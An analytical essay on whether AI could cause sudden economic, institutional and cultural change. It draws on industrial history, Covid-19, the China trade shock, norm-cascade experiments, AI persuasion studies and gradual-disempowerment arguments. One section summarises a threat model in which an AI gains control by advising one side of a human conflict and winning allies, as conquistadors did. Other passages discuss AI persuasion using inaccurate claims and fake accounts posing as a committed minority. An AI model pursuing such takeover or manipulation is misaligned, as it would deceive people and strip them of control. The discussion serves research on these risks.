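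These delays reflected a struggle over power as well as the time institutions needed to understand a new technology. Child labour in mills was publicly known by 1802, but most workers could not vote. They had to rely on petitions, strikes and sometimes machine-breaking, while landowners and employers had far more influence in Parliament.

Wages also began to rise around 1840, before most of these reforms. This fits Allen's view that investment ended the pause, and suggests the new laws did more for safety, children and political rights than for average pay.

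### Eighty years against one or two

In an October 2026 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took roughly 80 years, whereas the AI transformation is happening in one or two years and in many sectors at once, according to NDTV Profit. He warned that in the worst case, American unemployment could triple over the next decade if governments and businesses did nothing. His warning carries some weight because his 2024 estimate of what AI would add to productivity was one of the lowest.

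The comparison sets a completed period of history against the start of an unfinished one. Factories took eighty years to change the British economy as a whole. Firms in many industries can start using AI within one or two years, but that is too soon to know how the economy will look afterwards. CBS reported that overall American unemployment was still fairly steady, with weaker hiring and falling pay in some of the occupations most exposed to AI. An entrepreneur in the 1770s could also build a mill within a year or two, and Acemoglu's own worst case takes a decade. If we compare the first uses of each technology, or the full effects of each, the gap may be much smaller than in his figures.

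His point about breadth is stronger. A weaver's children could look for work in industries that had not yet been mechanized. If AI affects law, accounting, software and customer service in the same few years, displaced workers may find that the fields they would have moved into are cutting jobs too.

The contrast also leaves out how badly the slow transition went. British workers had eighty years to adjust, but their wages hardly rose for most of that time. More time helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to train people, share the gains or change the law.

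Finally, unlike Britain in 1771, the countries now facing AI already have labour inspectors, public schools, unemployment benefits and nearly universal voting rights, so they can adapt existing institutions instead of inventing them. But they might have to do so very quickly. If AI moved 40 times as fast as early industry, the lower end of Acemoglu's comparison, the 62 years between Arkwright's mill and the first factory inspectors would shrink to about 19 months.

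## What do sudden shocks such as Covid-19 show?

The Industrial Revolution took decades, so we can't learn much from it about how institutions cope when they have only weeks or months. Covid-19 is a better test, and at least one widely read essay has compared early 2020 with the present state of AI. Other writers compare superintelligence with the Spanish expeditions that overthrew large American states in the sixteenth century. The growth of Chinese exports after 2000 was a much slower shock than a pandemic, but the damage it did was still there nearly two decades later.

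### Why February 2020 looked harmless

People have read Matt Shumer's February 2026 essay *Something big is happening in AI* over 70 million times, according to Pavón's *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*. Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas, about three weeks before the entire world changed. He thought AI was at the same stage, when warnings still seem overblown. He wrote that AI already did the technical part of his own job, and he cited AI developers who expected it to do the same in law, finance, medicine and other office work within one to five years.

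The comparison with Covid-19 depends on exponential growth, which can be hard to notice until shortly before its effects become large. *Mathematical modelling of exponential growth as a rich learning environment* explains the pandemic with a riddle about algae that double in area every day and completely cover a pond after 60 days. The algae cover half the pond on day 59, but less than 1 per cent on day 53, when a visitor might not notice them.

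People underestimate exponential growth even in the middle of an outbreak. In late March 2020, with Swiss schools and most shops closed, Schonger and Sele asked 459 university students about an imaginary country with 974 cases (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Some were told that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day and had to estimate the number after 30 days. The correct answer is about a million, but the median answer was 15,000. That is much closer to the 8,600 or so they would have got by wrongly adding the first day's increase of 253 cases every day.

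Students made smaller errors when the question was framed differently. When the same growth rate was described as cases doubling every three days, their median answer was 256,000. When they were asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, their median answer was exactly right. They also greatly underestimated how many infections social distancing would prevent, but not how much time it would gain.

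American adults made a similar mistake about real cases. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked them to recall the case numbers for the previous five days. Participants overestimated the first three days and underestimated the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7 per cent on average. In another experiment, all participants knew that cases were doubling every three days, but some had to work out the next two weeks in steps. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than the others', and they were more willing to support a lockdown. A short explanation can therefore help correct the mistake, at least when the danger is already in the news.

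### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI has so far grown much more slowly than the virus did, which would give people far longer to notice. A virus that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month, after ten doublings. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, the same growth takes nearly six years, and at twice that pace it takes almost three.

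Pavón objects that a virus doesn't need human institutions to spread, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Shumer partly accepts this. He expects heavily regulated industries to adopt AI later, and says that disruption will take time to spread through the economy even after AI is capable of causing it. They therefore disagree about how long these obstacles will delay disruption, and Covid-19 can't settle that because the virus didn't face them.

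Shumer's evidence also differs from a count of Covid cases because it comes mostly from his own work in software, where AI has been unusually useful, and from conversations with people such as the managing partner of a law firm. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with almost the same title, Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but call the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

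The comparison with Covid-19 also has a selection problem. We remember February 2020 because the people who were worried turned out to be right. The swine flu pandemic of 2009 also caused alarm, but it was much milder than many had feared. People say "This seems overblown" before both disasters and false alarms. The comparison is a good argument for checking the growth rate instead of the current level, but a weak argument for any particular forecast about jobs.

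### What governments did in 2020

Governments had failed for years to act on warnings that a pandemic was inevitable, according to *COVID-19* (2021), an international review of the response by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Doctors in Wuhan spotted unusual clusters of pneumonia in late December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but too many countries then waited to see what would happen.

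PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reports the panel's finding that the WHO could have raised the alarm eight days earlier. If cases double every three days, they grow about sixfold in eight days and about a thousandfold in a month. But the panel also acknowledged that the WHO's declaration prompted little action when it came, and called February "a lost month". An earlier alarm would have helped only if governments had been ready to act on it.

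The Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports that several countries that acted immediately had low death tolls. This is some evidence that speed mattered, although these countries may also have differed in geography or experience of earlier outbreaks. D+C, a development magazine, gives the panel's figures for the pandemic's economic damage: $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021 and at least 115 million more people in extreme poverty.

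Governments were much quicker to replace lost income. The United States passed a relief law on 27 March 2020 and began sending most adults payments of up to $1,200 in mid-April. Britain announced on 20 March that it would pay 80 per cent of furloughed workers' wages, up to a limit, and employers could claim the money a month later. American unemployment programmes paid about $878 billion between April 2020 and September 2022, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

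Much of that money had to pass through systems that weren't built for it. Each American state runs its own unemployment programme, and GAO found that some of their computer systems were about 50 years old. Some states took weeks to start the new programmes, while those with modern systems were faster, according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). A review of 12 states blamed the backlog on outdated technology and too few staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report chronicles missteps by state unemployment agencies* (2021). Georgia's labour department, however, told state auditors that its delays came mainly from the number of claims, the new programmes and limited funding, and denied that a lack of automation was a factor, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *GDOL's Unemployment Insurance Pandemic Response*.

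The same weaknesses made fraud easier. Criminals stole at least $100 billion, or about 11 per cent of the $878 billion, according to a GAO estimate cited by the Bipartisan Policy Center (2024). Nextgov's *GAO tags unemployment insurance as 'high risk'* (2022) reports that nearly 19 per cent of unemployment payments in the 2021 fiscal year, or $78.1 billion, were improper, mainly because of identity theft. Improper payments include honest overpayments as well as fraud. A state agency can't replace a 50-year-old computer system or train thousands of claims staff in the few days it can take a legislature to approve hundreds of billions of dollars in spending.

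The task of income support was also easier in 2020 than it might be with AI. Payments had to keep people solvent until they could go back to work, and most of them did. American unemployment reached almost 15 per cent in April 2020 and was below 4 per cent by the end of 2021. If AI had taken over the work during the pandemic, the same payments would have kept people fed, but they would have had no jobs to return to.

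### A few hundred soldiers against an empire

Unlike Covid-19, AI might have aims of its own. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) explores what might happen if it did by looking at European commanders who gained control of rich and populous regions within a few years.

| Commander | European soldiers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 on landing in 1519 | Fall of the Aztec capital in 1521 |
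| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | Spanish control of the Inca empire, complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Portuguese control of major Indian Ocean ports by 1513 |

Kokotajlo argues that an AI would not need almost godlike technology to take over. The conquerors' steel armour, horses and guns gave them an advantage but did not make them invulnerable, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest of the conquerors' success to experience. The Spanish and Portuguese had conquered places before, and Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage much as Cortés had taken the Aztec one.

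In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings new allies, who make the next victory easier, so a force can win without being stronger than all its opponents at the start. By analogy, an AI might begin as an adviser to one side in a human conflict and end up in control of it, with people doing the fighting.

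Historians give the allies a much larger part. In Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Matthew Restall writes that less than 1 per cent of the attackers at the siege of the Aztec capital were Spaniards. Most of the rest came from neighbouring peoples, including many Aztec subjects. When the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68 others in late June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They returned in July, once the defenders were retreating. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without allies such as the city-state of Tlaxcala, which supplied tens of thousands of warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. Tlaxcala had its own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone, having resisted them for decades.

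The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition, sent to replace Cortés. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* estimates that it killed between a fifth and a third of the population within six months, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, and *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls it "the pivotal factor" in the Spanish victory. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés took an emperor hostage before the epidemic, that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic.

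The timing supports Kokotajlo on the first year of the campaign but less on the siege, when the defenders were also starving and sick. Disease probably did even more to keep Mexico under Spanish rule. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues estimate in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (2002) that later epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million people. In Peru, Pizarro arrived during a civil war and an epidemic. Afonso is therefore Kokotajlo's best case, but he wanted ports instead of whole empires and had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro.

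These objections weaken the claim that a small technological lead was enough, but the danger Kokotajlo had in mind remains, because his argument depends on a society being divided. Tlaxcala's leaders made a reasonable choice against a familiar enemy and ended up under a new empire. Companies or governments that gave an AI more control to beat a rival could make the same mistake.

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* notes, however, that the analogy depends on developers failing to align AI (to make it pursue the goals they intend) and on several AIs competing for power. People can test an AI system before relying on it, whereas the Aztecs had no chance to study the Spanish beforehand. Kokotajlo himself mentions perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, though he adds that the continent had no other empires as large for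 them to attack. The conquests were also less sudden than the dates suggest. Restall counts another 26 years of war in and around the former Aztec empire after its capital fell.

### Factory towns after 2000

The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. American makers of textiles, furniture and other goods then faced intense competition (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*). The shock was modest for the country as a whole, and it made many goods cheaper. Based on standard trade theory, economists expected workers who lost factory jobs to move to other industries or places.

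Other jobs mostly did not replace the factory jobs lost to Chinese imports. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares local areas that competed heavily with those imports with areas that competed less. It estimates that between 2000 and 2019 import competition lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, or 55 per cent of the total change. About 86 per cent of that loss appeared as lower overall employment, so out of every 1,000 working-age people, roughly 15 fewer had factory jobs and 13 fewer had any job.

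Population and employment outside manufacturing barely changed in the affected areas, according to slides by Autor and colleagues. Low-wage workers lost the most income. When a furniture factory closes, local shops and restaurants lose customers, so they may cut jobs rather than hire the laid-off workers. Autor and colleagues find that average real incomes fell in a substantial share of local areas, even on generous estimates of what people saved from cheaper imports.

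A national average can hide this. Suppose a country has 100 towns of equal size and income, and incomes rise by 2 per cent in 90 of them and fall by 8 per cent in the other ten. National income rises by 1 per cent, and a government that looked only at that figure would see no reason to act.

Import competition levelled off around 2010, but the damage was still there in 2019. This looks like hysteresis, though it isn't a clean example because Chinese imports remained after they stopped rising. Still, it shows that a labour market may not recover within nine years after a shock stops getting worse. Autor and colleagues find a similar pattern after the decline in coal jobs since the 1980s, so the problem isn't limited to trade with China.

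AI would affect different places than Chinese competition did. Much of the work it can do is in offices, often in large cities with many kinds of employer, and many of these workers have degrees and could move more easily than a furniture worker. These are reasons to expect a better recovery. But if AI affects many fields at once, as Acemoglu says, and keeps improving at the work people retrain for, as Shumer expects, the shock might not level off after ten years as the one from Chinese competition did.

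### Warning, response and recovery

More warning doesn't reliably produce a better response. American officials had ten years to watch factory employment fall in particular towns, far longer than anyone had in February 2020, yet the damage lasted longer than that from Covid-19. Some shocks give almost no notice. Nuclear crises have left leaders with days or even minutes to decide, and few people foresaw the revolutions of 1989. When there is time, a warning is most useful if someone has already decided what will happen when it comes. Governments hadn't agreed in advance what they would do when the WHO declared an emergency, so each started its own debate while cases doubled.

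The size of a shock is also a poor guide to how long it lasts. Unemployment rose by more than ten percentage points in the spring of 2020 and was back to normal within two years, whereas the much smaller loss of factory jobs to Chinese competition left the affected places poorer for at least two decades after it began. The main difference is that restaurants and airlines reopened, while the factories stayed closed. An AI shock could eliminate jobs as suddenly as the pandemic did and as permanently as Chinese competition did. People would then need emergency payments, but they would also need new work or a lasting source of income, and no government in these cases provided either as quickly as it sent out cheques.

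## Can beliefs and norms change suddenly?

The revolutions of 1989 surprised most people, including many who took part. Governments that had seemed secure for decades lost their public support within weeks. The best-known explanation also applies to everyday norms. A norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. It can therefore survive long after most people privately stop believing in it.

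### Why an unpopular norm can last

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses "preference falsification" to mean hiding one's real opinion because of social pressure. In his model, people decide which side to support in public by weighing the reward or punishment they expect from others against the discomfort of pretending. The reward or punishment depends on how many people support each side. People ignore the political outcome, because one person's support is too small to change who governs.

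If both considerations count equally, a simplified version of the model gives a short rule. A person publicly joins the opposition when

x + S > 1

Here x is the person's private preference, from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), and S is the share of people they expect to support the opposition in public. The table shows an invented society of 100 people, all of whom privately prefer the opposition.

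| Number of people | Private preference (x) | Join when expected support exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 30 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.60 | 40% |

If everyone expects that nobody will openly oppose the government, nobody does, and the government appears to have unanimous support. A rumour that 4 per cent of people oppose it changes nothing, but a rumour of 6 per cent leads the first ten people to join the opposition. That is enough to bring in the next 20, then the next 30 and finally everyone else, even though nobody has changed their private opinion.

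The cascade works like the riot in Granovetter's model, but Kuran explains where people's thresholds come from. In his model, the change also lasts, because once all 100 people support the opposition, none of them has a reason to switch back until the opposition's expected support falls below 40 per cent. A small shock can bring down the government, but restoring it would take a larger one, so this change meets the strict definition of a tipping point.

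The same thing could happen with a norm about AI. Suppose most people in an office use AI to write reports but hide it because they think their colleagues disapprove. If a survey reveals how many do it, open use could become normal within days.

### Why participants are surprised

People know their own private opinions but can only guess at everyone else's. Kuran shows that even well-informed people guessed badly. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, predicted victory in public but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. In early 1917, weeks before the Tsar fell, Lenin told Swiss listeners that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia.

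The same revolutions looked inevitable afterwards. People who had kept quiet began to talk about their grievances, so historians had plenty of causes to choose from. This makes it hard to learn warning signs from past revolutions, because much of the evidence became visible only after the government had lost control.

Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in a 1991 article, *Now out of Never*. He argued that East Europeans hid their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Their governments seemed invincible, but opposition could grow very quickly if enough people lost their fear. In the East German city of Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the police did not shoot. Two weeks later, about 300,000 marched. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

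Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. Poland held something close to a secret ballot that June. The communists had reserved 65 per cent of the seats in the lower house for themselves and their allies. The opposition movement Solidarity won every lower-house seat it was allowed to contest, and 99 of the 100 seats in the new upper house. This is good evidence that public obedience had hidden much opposition, at least in Poland.

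However, the collapse was less sudden than it looked. Curry's *Before the Fall* points to years of patient work by dissidents from Warsaw to Budapest. Mikhail Gorbachev had also made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the region's governments, so open opposition became less dangerous. A few people expected the collapse. Mueller's *The Revolutions of 1989* quotes an anonymous writer in a Polish underground paper who thought in May 1988 that the end of the era was close.

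The theory is also hard to test, because nobody recorded people's private opinions week by week. A writer who was in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague noted in The New York Review of Books that historians have since learned a lot about the diplomacy of 1989 but little about what brought people onto the streets. Kuran's model shows how a hidden majority can suddenly become visible, but we can't use it to predict which unpopular norms are close to collapse.

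### Ten groups and one photograph

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of a face. In every round, the computer paired people at random, and both partners typed a name for the person in the picture. According to the *Supplementary Materials* (2018), each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero.

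Participants saw only their own and their partner's answers, and nobody rewarded them for reaching agreement across the group. Each group still settled on a single name. A committed minority, who worked for the researchers, then began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and continued until the end.

The size of that minority determined the result. In five groups it was below 25 per cent, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five it was between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the other participants switched in all five. Where the minority was 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the minorities differed by a single committed person, and only the larger one succeeded.

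A minority of a quarter can overturn a norm because people learn from only a few encounters. Centola and colleagues found that they could predict about 80 per cent of choices by assuming that people use the name they have met most often in roughly their last 12 interactions. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance of meeting it at least seven times out of 12 is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches then makes the new name more common for everyone else. In simulations of large populations, the critical mass (the share of committed people needed to overturn a norm) was about 24 per cent.

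That figure can vary with conditions. In the same model, the critical mass rises to about 40 per cent if people remember their last 100 interactions, and falls below 10 per cent if they like the new convention twice as much as the old one. The experiment also can't locate the threshold precisely, because it tested only ten groups, and the largest minority that failed was 21 per cent while the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent.

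The larger limits come from the task. A name for a stranger's face has no moral or religious meaning, the old convention had existed only briefly, and a person who switched gave up only a few cents. The participants could not argue, form factions or punish anyone who switched. The committed minority also stayed until the end, so the experiment didn't test whether the new convention would have lasted without them. It shows that a minority can overturn a convention when people mainly want to match one another, a much narrower finding than the popular claim that 25 per cent of people can change a society.

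### Conventions among AI systems

AI systems increasingly exchange messages with each other, so they could develop conventions of their own. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the naming game for large language models (LLMs). Most groups had 24 copies of the same model. Two copies at a time each chose a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if their letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its own last five interactions and was not told about a wider group.

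The researchers tested four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one version of Anthropic's Claude. With every model, the whole group of copies came to agree on a letter, and with three of the models this happened within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 copies also agreed. Some letters won much more often than others, even when single copies had shown no preference, so a developer who tested only single copies would have missed the bias. In one test with two letters, a copy chose M 50.8 per cent of the time at first and 56.3 per cent by its third interaction, and the bias kept growing.

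Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed copies that always used the other letter. The critical mass ranged from 2 per cent, or one copy in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Groups of one Llama model abandoned the weaker letter without any committed minority. The range is much wider than in the human experiment, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to how groups of AI systems would behave.

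Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that when they asked the models about the setup, every answer described a game between two players rather than a population. They also argue that a model following a memorised script would keep to the established letter instead of giving way to a minority. This answer is convincing for the reversals, because training data showing that such games end in agreement would not show when to abandon that agreement. But the groups were made up of identical copies with only points at stake and included no people, so the experiment is evidence that groups of AI systems can tip, without showing that they would tip human groups.

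### What AI persuasion achieves

The most direct way for AI to change human culture would be to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

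| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

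The AI's main advantage was probably how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

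In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. So AI's advantage extended beyond stated beliefs to what people did with their money, although £1 is a small stake.

Most of the effect had faded after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments answered. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A shift of 1.9 points after a single conversation is still notable, but it would move someone from 50 on the scale to about 52.

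AI's more important advantage may be scale. A million conversations of 14 minutes each, the typical length in the policy experiments, would take human canvassers about 130 working years, whereas an AI company could run thousands at once. But participants in the experiments were paid and had agreed to the conversation. Outside a survey, a campaign has to find people who will read long messages from a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms' identity checks could also stop AI from reaching its audience.

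### Borrowed words and artificial friends

AI could also influence culture without trying to persuade anyone, because people pick up habits from what they read. The clearest measurements are of individual words. In 2025, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated that authors had used language models for at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, based on words that suddenly became common in such abstracts after the release of ChatGPT.

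Speech has changed as well. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed nearly 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", up to 51 per cent more often than in the previous three years. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with AI's help, so this doesn't prove that people had absorbed the words. Even if they had, their opinions may not have changed.

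The larger worry is that AI could make writing and thinking more uniform. People would learn from AI text, and developers would train new models on what those people wrote. That is a feedback loop in principle, but we can't measure its strength by counting words. New words have long spread through newspapers, radio and television, usually without changing what people believe about religion or politics.

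AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, might have a deeper influence because the contact is repeated and personal. The evidence so far mostly concerns loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least briefly. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and socialised less with other people by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

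Neither result shows that companions change what people value. Companions might do so, since messages from someone we know can be unusually effective, and a companion could return to the same subject every day. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations would move a person by 19 points, but if later conversations only renewed the effect of the first, the shift would stay at 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues list whether the effects add up as a question for future research, and the answer matters more for long-term cultural change than the size of the first day's effect.

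### Could these effects add up to a tipping point?

All three routes can start a cultural change, but a tipping point also requires feedback. For persuasion, the loop gain is the number of other people each persuaded person then persuades. If that number is 0.2, the total effect is 1.25 times the initial effect. The persuasion experiments measured only the initial effect, so the gain is unknown.

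AI might be more effective at changing what people think others believe. In the invented society above, the government fell because people came to expect 6 per cent opposition instead of 4 per cent. Someone who ran enough convincing AI accounts could create that impression without changing anyone's private opinion. The accounts could also act as a committed minority. If 100 of them joined an online forum with 300 regular members, they would make up 25 per cent of the forum, and they could keep promoting their position indefinitely, unlike human activists, who may get tired or give in.

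This is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it would work so neatly. Forum members can leave, ban suspicious accounts or check with people they know, which participants in the naming game could not do. Once people suspect that many accounts are fake, they may also stop believing in real opposition. An unpopular norm could then last longer, because people who dislike it would have even less reason to think others agree with them. AI could therefore make sudden change less likely in some societies and more likely in others.

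Fragmented audiences have a similar double effect. Norms can flip quickly within a group, but the change has trouble spreading to other groups. Suppose 250 committed people want to change a convention in ten separate communities of 1,000. If they are all in one community, they make up a quarter of it and may succeed there. If they are spread evenly, they make up 2.5 per cent of each and will probably fail everywhere. A few AI systems that talk to people in every group could spread a change between groups, but only if the systems all encouraged the same change.

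If rival campaigns use equally persuasive AI, their efforts could partly cancel out, as rival advertising often does. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power might then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their systems will argue for. A small bias shared by the few most popular systems could matter more than a large bias in a single campaign, because nobody would argue the other side as effectively.

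Religion, family and national identity are harder to change than a naming convention because people value them for more than agreement with others. In Kuran's terms, a person who cares more about integrity than about social rewards may never switch, however many others do. The Soviet Union discouraged religion for about seventy years, yet the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31 per cent in 1991 to 72 per cent in 2008, according to the Pew Research Center. Religious practice changed much less than affiliation over the same period, as the share who attended services at least once a month rose only from 2 to 7 per cent.

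Families also pass on language, faith and loyalties through years of daily contact. A 14-minute conversation can't match that, but an AI companion that a child talks to every day might. Even if everyone who became an adult after a certain year held a new view, though, it would take about 30 years to reach half of all adults if nobody else changed their mind. Norms that people follow mainly because others do, such as those about using AI at work or having an AI partner, could change much faster.

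## Would people drift, resist or act before superintelligence arrives?

If using AI at work becomes normal, people may hand over many decisions to it, each for a sensible reason. Some researchers think people could lose control of their societies this way without reaching a point where they might have refused. Others expect people to resist, perhaps before superintelligence exists.

### Losing influence without a takeover

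*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could end in a permanent loss of human control even if no AI seizes power. People exert some control deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but much of their influence exists because economies, states and cultures can't run without them. An employer has to offer tolerable conditions to keep its staff, and a government that turns everyone against it may lose its taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work, people would no longer be needed and would lose that influence, even if they could still vote.

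Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A long general strike would soon leave it short of money. If AI then replaces most workers and wage taxes supply only 5 per cent of revenue, the same strike would hardly affect the budget. A threat by one large AI company to move abroad might affect it a great deal.

People normally use one part of society to correct another. When a company mistreats its workers, journalists report it and voters demand a law. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the economy, the state and culture could instead weaken one another:

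- As companies earn more from AI and pay less in wages, they have more money for lobbying and for the media people watch, while workers have less to spend on either.
- A government that depends on AI for growth and defence has a reason to drop rules that keep people in charge of companies. It can also use AI to monitor critics and shape what schools teach.
- If people get their news, advice and friendship from AI, they may come to see AI management as normal, and then buy and vote accordingly.

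The decline could become hard to reverse without a dramatic event, even if each step could be undone when it was taken. A hospital that lets AI plan its staff rotas can go back to human planners next month. Twenty years later, the planners may have retired, nobody may be training new ones, and the hospital's insurers and suppliers may work at a speed that people can't match. But Kulveit and colleagues don't measure how strongly each part of society affects the others, so they explain how the decline could feed itself but don't establish that it would.

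### Predictions that change what happens

In August 2026, Jedlička replied that this account treats people as onlookers. He objected that it leaves out negative feedback, reasoning that people respond to what they think AI will do, so a prediction about AI can affect whether it comes true.

Some predictions about AI could come true because people believe them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that American companies were hiring fewer entry-level workers and giving AI as the reason. That doesn't prove AI was the cause, but an employer who believes the warning may stop training juniors before any AI can replace them. Five years later, the company would have too few experienced staff and would have to buy AI to fill the gap. Similarly,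 if the United States and China each expect the other to build superintelligence first, both have a reason to hurry.

A self-defeating prediction fails because people believe it and act on it, which makes it hard to tell from a false alarm. If Amodei's warning about junior jobs persuaded a government to subsidise them, the jobs might survive and the warning would look wrong. Programmers spent years fixing old software before 1 January 2000. Few computers failed that day, and people still argue about how much of the work was necessary.

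A prediction can lead some people to work towards the predicted outcome and others to work against it. Jedlička's example is Karl Marx, who predicted that industrial society would lead to conflict between workers and owners. His followers used the theory to organise workers, while his opponents organised against them, and both groups changed the society he had described.

In the research that Jedlička draws on, discontent becomes a movement only when people also have a shared account of who is to blame, an organisation with money and members, and a political opening. When a company dismisses staff, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI caused the redundancies. A movement that succeeds then creates opponents. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a bloc of people who have lost work or independence. Personal feelings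 could strengthen either side, since someone who grew up with an AI carer might defend it, while someone who felt that AI was running their life might rebel.

Jedlička also thinks skilled office workers may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. One of his examples is Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. The strike changed how one industry used AI, but the writers were protecting their pay and credits rather than trying to stop superintelligence.

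Jedlička counts a reaction to the expectation of superintelligence as a social singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests, delays and hostile opinion polls are not enough. Such a reaction might prevent superintelligence, or it might fail and leave the opponents of superintelligence weaker. He also expects results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because they have very different institutions for dealing with unemployment and controlling companies.

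### Machine-breaking in England

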